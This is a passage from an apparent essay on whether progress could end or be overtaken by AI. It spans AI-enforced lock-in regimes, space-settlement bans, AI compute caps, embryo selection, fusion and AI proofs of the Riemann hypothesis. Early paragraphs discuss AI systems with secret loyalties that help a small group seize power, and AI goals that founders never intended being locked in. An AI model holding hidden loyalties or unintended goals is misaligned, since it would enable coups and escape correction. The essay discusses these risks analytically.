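
Third, the regime needs someone to carry out its orders, and every past dictator has depended on people who might refuse. AI police, soldiers and officials could all share the stored goals, and they wouldn't age or need successors who might have different ideas. They could also watch everyone at once, which no secret police has had enough staff to do.

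Fourth, the regime must survive outside threats. Spreading its computers over several continents or planets would protect it from most natural disasters. Rivals are a bigger problem, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that the regime starts with the backing of most of the world's economic and military power. It might then last for millions of years, with aliens among the few remaining dangers.

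The second step holds for random errors, which would stop mattering because adding copies takes very few resources. But copying can't remove an original flaw. If the AI started with goals its founders didn't intend, all fifteen copies would share them. The argument therefore depends on people being able to give an AI the goals they intend, which current methods don't do reliably. If people failed at this, lock-in might still happen, but with goals that nobody had chosen.

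*Here Are The Pathways* lists ways a small group could use AI to seize power, including AI systems with secret loyalties and much better surveillance. It recommends auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties before anyone relies on them. Once AI does the work of the army and the police, such an audit may be the last chance to prevent a coup.

### Would a permanent regime forbid research?

Lock-in preserves whatever a regime's founders choose, and they might choose free inquiry, fast growth or a city on Mars. They would need a separate reason to end research.

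The most obvious motive is self-protection. A new weapon or a smarter AI could bring the regime down, so its leaders might confiscate research computers and close laboratories. But they would also have reasons to continue research themselves, such as curing their own diseases, deflecting asteroids, and preparing for any aliens who had kept developing technology. The regime would therefore probably monopolize research instead of ending it. Progress would seem to have ended for everyone else, while the regime's own AI systems kept making discoveries. That would not be truncation, since somebody would still gain the new abilities.

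A regime is more likely to halt progress completely if it wants very little or sincerely believes that seeking new knowledge is wrong. If its robots supplied everything its founders asked for and its defences looked sufficient, it might prefer a world it understood to one that could surprise it.

Bostrom's vulnerable-world hypothesis is a more respectable reason to stop progress. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology. Nuclear weapons need rare material and large factories. If physics had allowed anyone to make one in a kitchen, cities might not have survived the twentieth century, and nobody knew beforehand that physics ruled this out.

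If one major invention in 1,000 were a black ball, the chance of drawing 1,000 inventions without finding one would be about 37 per cent, and after 5,000 it would be less than 1 per cent. Even so, Bostrom does not argue for ending invention. He thinks that stopping it everywhere is hardly realistic, and that the loss would be great enough to count as an existential catastrophe itself. He prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as vaccines. He also discusses two ways to survive black balls: policing that could stop almost any individual from using one, and global governance that could stop any state.

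Those remedies carry their own risk. Surveillance good enough to catch one person making a plague in a garage could also catch one person doing banned physics research. A government that built it to keep progress safe would leave a later government most of what it needed to end progress. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny, but the hypothesis doesn't settle which risk is greater, because nobody knows whether there is an undiscovered technology that would destroy civilization by default.

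### Should people wait before settling space?

Some proposals would restrict expansion into space but not research. The mildest is the *long reflection*, which Ord and MacAskill have developed. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, working out what kind of future is worth building, and only then make decisions it can't take back.

Space settlement involves many such decisions. A probe travelling at half the speed of light is almost impossible to recall, and the first group to claim a star system may keep it. AI could also force people to choose in a hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines all the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening within a decade, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the negotiators would have chosen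 a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours. The paper recommends starting now on legal rules for property in space, before anyone is rich enough to ignore them.

Waiting would only slightly reduce how much of the universe we could eventually reach. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range each year. Waiting 10,000 years to reflect would therefore lose about 0.0002 per cent of them. But people who hoped to live on Mars themselves would never get the chance.

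Hanson objects that a long reflection would need a world government strong enough to stop anyone from acting on their own conclusions, and that after centuries in power, this government might find reasons to continue the reflection forever. His objection is serious because the plan has no natural end. People could always learn more about what is valuable, and the officials who decide when to stop would lose their jobs by stopping. People would give up less if they could settle the solar system and only flights to other stars were restricted, but that restriction would still have to be enforced.

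Other writers oppose expansion for reasons that wouldn't go away with time. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Dark Skies* (2020), argues that settling the solar system would make human extinction more likely. Technology that can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it, and independent colonies might one day have a reason to do so. Deudney would keep satellites and science but give up colonies, at least until people have solved their political problems on Earth. The philosopher Émile Torres goes further, arguing that settlers around different stars would evolve into different species with different beliefs, too far apart to share a government or trust one another. Each would fear a surprise attack, and Torres expects constant insecurity and frequent war.

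*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, argues that aggression comes from natural selection, and that beings who design their own descendants could leave it behind. But two peaceful civilisations might still arm themselves, whatever their ancestry, if neither could verify that the other was peaceful. The paper is more persuasive about the galaxy-destroying weapons Torres mentions, since pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take as much energy as converting over 3,000 suns entirely into energy. It also points out that messages between planets take only minutes or hours, so the argument that distance makes space ungovernable doesn't apply to Mars.

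The same paper warns that staying on Earth means eventual extinction, and puts the chance of a sufficiently large asteroid impact at about 1 in 100 million a year. This is a good reason to leave eventually but a poor reason to hurry, because the risk over a delay of 10,000 years would be only 1 in 10,000. A civilisation that stayed on Earth could also deflect asteroids, if it accepted the danger Deudney describes.

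A ban on expansion might be easiest to enforce soon. In an interview published by Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying regularly, and whether the country could use that lead to lock rivals out of space. The country that imposed such a ban on others would probably still expand itself. A ban that applied to everyone would become harder to keep as industry spread, and one successful launch of a self-replicating probe could make it pointless. If the solar system had 1,000 independent settlements, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per year of secretly launching such a probe, the chance of at least one launch within the first year would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1,000).

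### Stopping AI without stopping technology

Most people who want to halt AI don't want to halt other technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes to "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. He considers the combination dangerous because it would let machines replace people altogether. His proposal would allow systems with only one or two of these features, however powerful, provided people could control them. He calls these systems Tool AI and expects them to speed up science and transform medicine.

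Under Aguirre's plan, governments would track the computing power that companies use for AI. They would set hard caps on how much anyone may use to train or run a system, and build the limits into the chips. Developers of AI with all three features would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. The riskiest systems would need proof of safety before anyone could build them. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could start with them.

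The caps would weaken with time. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level has been falling about threefold each year. If a government set the cap at a thousandth of what dangerous AI needs today, better algorithms would, at that rate, make it possible to train dangerous AI under the cap in a little over six years (log₃ 1,000 ≈ 6.3). Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under a cap, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. But a permanent ban would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research on algorithms, and it would then begin to look like a ban on part of computer science. AI agents have also become much more autonomous since March 2025, so it is now harder to distinguish tools from agents.

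Mechanize thinks AI tools that assist workers can't last anyway, because a robot that cleans a room alone will always beat a person with a better vacuum cleaner. Drago replies that people will pay a lot for AI that keeps them employable, and that the few researchers able to advance AI can choose what to build. He admits that this market may disappear once enough customers have lost their jobs. Unlike Aguirre, who relies on law, Drago therefore needs such AI to be built before that happens.

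The strongest objection to banning transformative AI is that the ban might permanently prevent many other advances. Verfassungsblog notes that even philosophers who fear AI have mostly wanted someone to develop it eventually, because it could help people survive other dangers. Without machines that do research, a shrinking population could also run out of researchers. In the earlier illustration, in which a Mars city needs twice today's knowledge and the population falls by 1 per cent a year, AI tools would have to make every remaining researcher at least 2.3 times as productive, permanently. Good tools might achieve that. If they didn't, the ban would cause truncation, and its supporters would have unintentionally prevented space settlement.

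This objection applies to a permanent ban but not to a pause. Aguirre allows that humanity might build more powerful AI later, once it has learned how to do so safely. If the population shrank by 1 per cent a year during a century-long pause, about three billion people would remain, enough to resume the work. The people who died during the pause would lose the most. Mechanize emphasises the cures that full automation could bring to people alive today, and about 60 million people die every year. Whether the chance to save some of them outweighs the risk of continuing depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone and how much safer a pause would make it.

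### Would rivals break a halt?

*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, lists four ways a race to build superhuman AI can end: the racers agree to stop or an outside power makes them; one wins and stops the others; they destroy each other's ability to continue; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. No racer will stop alone, because each expects the others to rush ahead.

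An agreement can hold if cheating doesn't pay. Let G be what a country would gain from a secret project, F the penalty if others discover it, and q the chance that they do. The country has a reason to comply when

q × F > (1 − q) × G

To deter a secret project, the penalty needs to be only a ninth of the gain if inspectors would catch nine projects in ten, but nine times the gain if they would catch one in ten. Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes detection more likely. However, a country that secretly built superintelligence might become too powerful for anyone to punish, and the penalty would then be close to zero. Inspectors must therefore find the project before it succeeds, and the penalty has to include shutting it down.

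| Route to a halt | Who has to cooperate | What would most likely break it |
|---|---|---|
| Let a project lapse, as with Apollo | Only those who pay for it | Somebody else becomes interested |
| Pause superhuman AI | Every country that can get enough advanced chips | Secret projects and better algorithms |
| Ban flights to other stars | Everyone with large industry in space | One successful launch |
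| End all research by agreement | Every government, for good | War, or a new generation that disagrees |
| End all research with AI enforcement | One dominant power or alliance at the start | Rivals who resist before it is secure, or a flaw in its AI's goals |

A pause on superhuman AI looks difficult but possible for some years, because it needs the cooperation of only a few governments and chip companies. Fear might motivate them, as it motivated some limits on nuclear weapons. Countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes counted by Verfassungsblog, but nine countries have the bomb today, so that success was incomplete. A voluntary end to all research is far less plausible, because every country would lose a lot and every later government would have to maintain it.

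AI enforcement is the only route here that could plausibly last for millions of years, but it requires the technology that most supporters of a halt want to prevent. A regime that used AI to enforce a halt would first have to develop very capable AI, along with the robots and weapons to defeat everyone who objected. AI that advanced could probably work out within a few years how to build a city on Mars, unless slow experiments delayed it. If the regime then ended all research, many technologies might never be invented. But the knowledge needed to build the Mars city might already exist by then, in which case people would be stuck on Earth because the regime had forbidden them to leave.

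## Which inventions and discoveries might never be made, or never by people?

If nobody stops research, someone should eventually make most of the inventions people now hope for. AI may make some of them before people do, and it may make others unnecessary. A smaller set of discoveries is already impossible for both people and machines because the evidence has disappeared.

### Raising human intelligence

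Before AI improved so quickly, biology looked like a plausible route to minds better than today's best. Couples who use IVF can test several embryos and pick the one whose DNA predicts the highest intelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated how much this could achieve. They assumed that genetic differences between embryos from the same parents have a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so

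expected gain = 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten would add only about seven more points. These figures also assume that a DNA test predicts the genetic differences perfectly. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selecting embryos with the tests then available would gain about 2.5 points.

Even with better tests, a child selected as an embryo in 2027 won't be old enough to start a research career until around 2050, about twenty years after the median forecast for general AI. Shulman and Bostrom described how scientists might avoid waiting between generations by growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells and repeating the selection several times in the laboratory, but the last generation would still have to grow up.

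AI will therefore probably overtake embryo selection as a route to greater intelligence unless somebody halts AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares want such a halt and have suggested that smarter people might then find a safe way forward. A century-long pause would leave time for about four generations. Parents might also want embryo selection for other reasons, such as avoiding disease, and AI wouldn't remove those reasons.

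*Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI*, a post on LessWrong, lists genetic engineering, longer lives and space travel among the things people could pursue without advanced AI. One commenter replied that treatments for ageing are hard to improve by trial and error, because nobody can be sure a treatment has failed until the patient has irreversibly aged. A trial that follows people from age 50 until death could easily take 40 years. AI might shorten such trials by predicting the results from early changes in the body, though researchers would still need long-term data to check the predictions.

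The order of inventions matters a great deal to people who are already old, because a treatment that arrives in 2040 instead of 2070 could save someone who is 60 today. The LessWrong post includes a guess that extending human life indefinitely and reconstructing a well-preserved brain would both be trivial for a superintelligence, but it gives no estimate of how long either would take.

### Brain emulation as a path to digital minds

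*Whole brain emulation* would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for it in 2008. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described a society in which such copies do nearly all the work, and guessed that this might happen within about a century. He expected emulation to arrive before other kinds of AI that could replace people.

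AI developers trained their systems on text instead of scanning brains. Brain mapping has advanced much more slowly than AI. Scientists published a map of the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986 and one of the roughly 139,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly in 2024, so the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every 4.3 years. A complete map of a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, would take another 19 doublings. At the same pace, it would arrive around 2107.

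Two maps are too few for a reliable forecast, and mapping will probably speed up because AI already helps to trace neurons in brain images. But emulating a brain takes more than a map. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't reproduce all of its behaviour, partly because they can't tell from the wiring how strongly each connection acts.

Epoch AI's Denain and Ho list brain emulation among the few technologies with detailed engineering roadmaps, but in July 2026 they knew of no public estimate of how quickly a large population of AI researchers could develop it.

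AI could replace brain emulations as digital workers, but it wouldn't replace a copy of a particular person. People who hope to survive as uploads would still want emulation, and AI might make it possible sooner. Emulation may never work if scanning misses something essential about the brain, but AI's early arrival wouldn't be the cause.

### Colliders and fusion plants

Some scientific projects have official schedules that run decades past the median forecast for general AI. The longest is for the Future Circular Collider, which the European laboratory CERN wants to build in a new tunnel about 91 kilometres long near Geneva.

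| Project | Purpose | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Future Circular Collider, first stage | Collide electrons and positrons to measure the Higgs boson precisely | Late 2040s |
| Future Circular Collider, second stage | Collide protons at several times today's highest energy | 2070s |
| ITER, an international reactor in France | Test fusion with deuterium and tritium, without generating electricity | 2039 |
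| STEP, a British prototype | Supply fusion power to the grid | 2040 |
| ARC, from the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Sell fusion power | Early 2030s |

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued generally for leaving some research to AI. A discovery is usually valuable because people learn something earlier than they otherwise would. If much more capable researchers will soon exist, working on a question now may only bring the answer a few years sooner. Bostrom therefore suggested postponing work on some eternal questions and focusing on making the arrival of superintelligence go well.

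He didn't apply this argument to colliders, and it works less well for them than for pure mathematics. An AI could think of many new theories of particle physics, but it would need measurements to find out which are true. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, after CERN had built a large enough machine. If AI made theories much easier to produce, more of them would be waiting to be tested.

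Mark Thomson, who became CERN's director-general in January 2026, has compared what machine learning could do for particle physics with what AI has done for protein structures. This supports having both AI and a collider. CERN expects its member states to decide around 2028 whether to build the first stage, which would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. Waiting five years to see what AI can do would be a small delay for a plan that runs to the end of the century. It might keep CERN from digging a tunnel for a machine that better accelerator technology could make obsolete. But experienced engineers might leave meanwhile, and research would stop for longer after the present collider shuts down in the early 2040s.

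A sensible compromise is to start the slow parts early and make the design choices late. Geological surveys take time however clever the designers are, but CERN could choose the magnets for the second stage decades from now. The same compromise applies to fusion, because neutrons damage a reactor's walls gradually and engineers need years of exposure to learn how well a material lasts.

AI has also given fusion companies new customers. In 2025, Google agreed to buy half the output of the first ARC plant, and Microsoft has a similar deal with the fusion company Helion. These deals make it more likely that AI will speed up fusion's arrival. Fusion could still be outcompeted by very cheap solar power, and then people might know how to build fusion plants but hardly build any. This would be overtaking, since the knowledge would exist and a spacecraft far from the Sun could still use it.

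### When to launch a slow probe

The same question arises for interstellar probes, where the answer is easy to calculate. In *Interstellar Travel* (2006), Andrew Kennedy considered travellers who expect ships to keep getting faster. Later travellers will overtake them if they leave too early, but if they wait too long, they lose more time at home than they save on the way. Kennedy called the search for the best departure date the *wait calculation*.

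The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.24 light-years away. Suppose that a probe launched today could travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, and that the highest possible speed doubles every 50 years. The trip would take 424 years now, so a probe that leaves after w years arrives after

total time = w + 424 / 2^(w/50)

| Years until launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Length of trip | Years from now until arrival |
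|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 424 years | 424 |
| 50 | 2% | 212 years | 262 |
| 100 | 4% | 106 years | 206 |
| 128 | 5.9% | 72 years | 200 |
| 150 | 8% | 53 years | 203 |
| 200 | 16% | 27 years | 227 |

A probe that leaves a century from now therefore arrives 218 years before one that leaves today. The best time to launch is when the trip would take 50 / ln 2 years, or about 72, because after that each extra year of waiting shortens the trip by less than a year.

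The same mathematics applies to long computations. In 1999, astronomers at the University of Arizona calculated that if computers double in speed every 18 months, anyone with a computation that would take more than 26 months should wait and buy a faster computer.

No existing spacecraft comes close to 1 per cent of light speed. Voyager 1, which left in 1977, travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would need roughly 75,000 years to travel as far as Proxima Centauri. If the doublings started from that speed, the best launch date would be about 500 years away and the probe would arrive about 573 years from now. Engineers at Johns Hopkins University have proposed a faster probe that could leave in 2036 to explore only the space just beyond the solar system. At its planned speed, reaching Proxima Centauri would take about 38,000 years. Breakthrough Starshot, a project announced in 2016, aimed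 to send craft weighing a few grams at 20 per cent of light speed within about a generation, but it has no firm launch date.

Kennedy thought that a sudden leap in travel technology was too unlikely to be worth waiting for. Transformative AI makes such a leap more likely. If AI made half the speed of light possible in 50 years, a probe launched then would arrive 58 years from now. About a year after its launch, it would pass a probe launched today at 1 per cent of the speed of light.

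The calculation assumes that somebody will still be able to launch later. Suppose instead that there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that interstellar flight becomes permanently impossible, for example because of a catastrophe or a ban. The chance that a launch would still be possible in a century would then be about 61 per cent (0.995^100). In the other 39 per cent of cases, a slow probe that had already been launched and needed no help from Earth would be useful. It would explore slowly, but it would be an inexpensive precaution against progress ending.

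### The mathematics of 2026

Machines have already made famous discoveries that people expected to make themselves. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all but the simplest zeros of the zeta function, a formula closely connected to the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If they do, the primes are spread out about as evenly as they can be.

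*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, rather than an ordinary paper. This is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two leading organisations in the Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. As ordinary text, the proof would be about 60,000 pages long. (Alpöge had first given a figure of more than 250,000 pages, but later called it a joke.) Reading it at ten pages a day would take more than 16 years.

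The date of the proof surprised forecasters. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who noted that only a week earlier they had still expected a proof around 2035. A forecast of when people will discover something can therefore be wrong because a machine discovers it first, even when forecasters know AI is improving quickly.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such "exotic" sphere, and that the papers extend the result to infinitely many.

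OpenAI's model built on ideas that people had developed. One of its two proofs relies on mathematical objects called lasagna modules, which Kim Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Lean has checked the other proof but not yet this one, so Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, invites mathematicians and their AIs to help formalise it. Morrison was excited to see the programme succeed.

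Such results are no longer rare. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts in a single OpenAI release on 6 October, each presenting a solution to a well-known open problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about half of all new mathematics papers disclose some AI contribution, and the share that had such a contribution is probably higher.

### Who made these discoveries?

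The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit and responsibility for people. Quanta Magazine's November article on authorship reports that AI companies follow different rules. OpenAI signs such papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers.

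David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told the magazine that authorship combines several roles. Traditionally, an author had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions about the work. An AI may have the idea and write the text, but it can't be embarrassed by an error or build a career on the result. The Riemann proof is a mixed case, because it seems to have required Alpöge's expertise as well as Claude's.

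If AI is the first to prove a result such as the Riemann hypothesis, people who hoped to become famous for proving it permanently lose that chance. But a person can still find a different proof or be the first to understand the AI's proof. Alessandro Masullo, for example, has a 940-page manuscript on a separate approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though he says it is far from ready.

### Does a proof count if nobody understands it?

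In September, before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration about AI, which Tao (2026) reproduces in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies using them as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it usually required new ideas. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI quickly tells people whether statements are true or false, they might skip that process and gain little insight.

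*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) makes a similar distinction, calling theorems and proofs the residue of mathematics and human understanding its product. On this view, the Riemann hypothesis remains largely undiscovered by people. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), objected that the purpose of mathematics is to answer "why?" and that this proof doesn't.

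Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen points out that mathematicians often use theorems they haven't fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages that hardly anyone could absorb alone. Nguyen also thinks a mathematical truth can be valuable whether or not anyone understands it.

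Both sides are right about different uses of a proof. Many papers prove results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their authors can now drop that assumption without reading any of the proof's 17 million lines. Someone who hoped the proof would reveal a new connection between primes and other mathematics has gained much less so far.

That second gain may only be delayed. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao 2026), published on the day of the Riemann announcement, ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. At the top was a proof that an idealised fluid without friction can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. Its authors relied heavily on AI but produced a version that people can read. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026)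 also looks forward to learning how the Riemann proof works as mathematicians come to understand it together.

AI could also help with the explanation. Alpöge suspects that most of the Riemann proof is unnecessary. If a later model cut it from 60,000 pages to 600, someone reading ten pages a day could finish it in two months. But a short proof may not exist. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Later proofs are simpler, but they still need a computer.

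The larger danger is that too few people will want or be able to do this work. M. Levent Doğan, who also responded to the declaration, argues that universities share the blame because they have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, expects correct proofs to become easy to produce and shared understanding of why they matter to become scarce. If universities stop training people to understand new results, or students see no reason to learn, people will have handed mathematics over to AI, even if every proof is public.

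Mathematicians also need suitable problems to learn on. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that AI is using up good open problems and that they may become scarce. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can attract a huge AI effort to solve it first, so researchers may stop sharing promising ideas. Students can still practise on solved problems, as chess players study old games, but this is less attractive to those who took up mathematics to find something new.

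### Could important discoveries run out?

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people believe it has solved chess and Go. In one sense it can't, because there will always be another theorem to prove. Chess has a finite number of positions, but there are infinitely many mathematical statements, and Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of basic rules covering ordinary arithmetic can settle all of them.

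Most of those theorems would be dull, however. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers whether a world could remain interesting once technology has matured and machines can do everything better than people. He suggests that fundamental discoveries may run out even though new facts, such as the existence of another asteroid, don't. If only a limited number of ideas are as important as evolution or relativity, a civilisation that does research quickly may find most of them early.

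If 1,000 such discoveries remained and researchers made half of the remaining ones each decade, only about one would be left after a century. Nobody knows how many there are, or whether each discovery raises more questions than it answers. A finite number seems more plausible for the basic laws of physics than for mathematics, where people can keep inventing new structures to study.

Important discoveries would run out in this way because somebody had already made them. People might still regret that machines had made them first. Bostrom suggests that people could set themselves goals whose difficulty depends on rules they choose, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. A club of physicists could agree to derive relativity without asking an AI. They could enjoy working it out, although everyone else would already know the answer.

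### What nobody can recover

Some knowledge disappears before anyone records it, and greater intelligence can recover it only if enough traces remain. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it turned a library of papyrus scrolls in Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal. The scrolls are too fragile to open by hand, but since 2023 researchers have used machine learning to read passages from X-ray scans. This worked because the ink had survived, but no method could recover the text of a scroll that had burned to ash and blown away.

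Extinct species are a similar case. Biologists have named about two million species, and many others will die out before anyone describes them. DNA lasts longer in the cold, but Morten Allentoft and colleagues estimated in 2012, from bones of extinct birds called moa, that even at −5°C the last links in a DNA strand would break after about 6.8 million years. The last large dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. An AI could design an animal that looked like a *Tyrannosaurus* and fitted every known fossil, but nobody could check how closely its genome matched the original.

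Languages leave even fewer traces when nobody writes them down. British settlers destroyed most of Aboriginal Tasmanian society in the nineteenth century, and its languages survive mainly as word lists. Linguists aren't sure how many languages there were. An AI might find patterns in the lists that people have missed, but it can't reconstruct stories that nobody recorded.

In 2021, Lindell Bromham and colleagues estimated that about 1,500 of the roughly 7,000 languages still spoken could stop being spoken by the end of this century. They warned that losses could reach one a month within 40 years if communities don't get more support. At that rate, 120 languages would be lost every decade. Cheap AI that could help speakers record and teach their languages would therefore be much more useful in 2030 than in 2080. The same is true of tools that help biologists describe threatened species.

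Fast progress could also destroy evidence. If the first ships to Mars carried microbes from Earth, it might become impossible to tell whether Mars ever had life of its own. Machines that took Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm would erase a record of impacts that goes back about four billion years. They could scan the planet first, but they couldn't later run a test that needed the original rock.

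The expansion of the universe causes the largest irreversible loss, regardless of what people decide. By Ord's estimate, nearly one galaxy a year moves permanently out of range of even Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes. People can still see old light from these galaxies, but nobody on Earth will see what happens in them from now on.

Lawrence Krauss and Robert Scherrer argued in 2007 that in about 100 billion years, astronomers in our galaxy will be unable to see any galaxies beyond its immediate neighbours. Those astronomers will lack the main evidence that the universe is expanding. Unless they inherit records from an earlier civilisation, they may never discover the expansion, however intelligent they are.

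Knowledge of the past and of distant places is therefore the clearest case of discovery being cut short, because neither people nor machines can recover a fact that has left no trace within reach. Progress in embryo selection, fusion and mathematics would be cut short only if all research ended. Even when a fact is lost, it may still be possible to gain the ability it would have provided. If the skin of an extinct frog contained a useful painkiller, an AI might design the same molecule from scratch, but nobody would know that the frog had made it.
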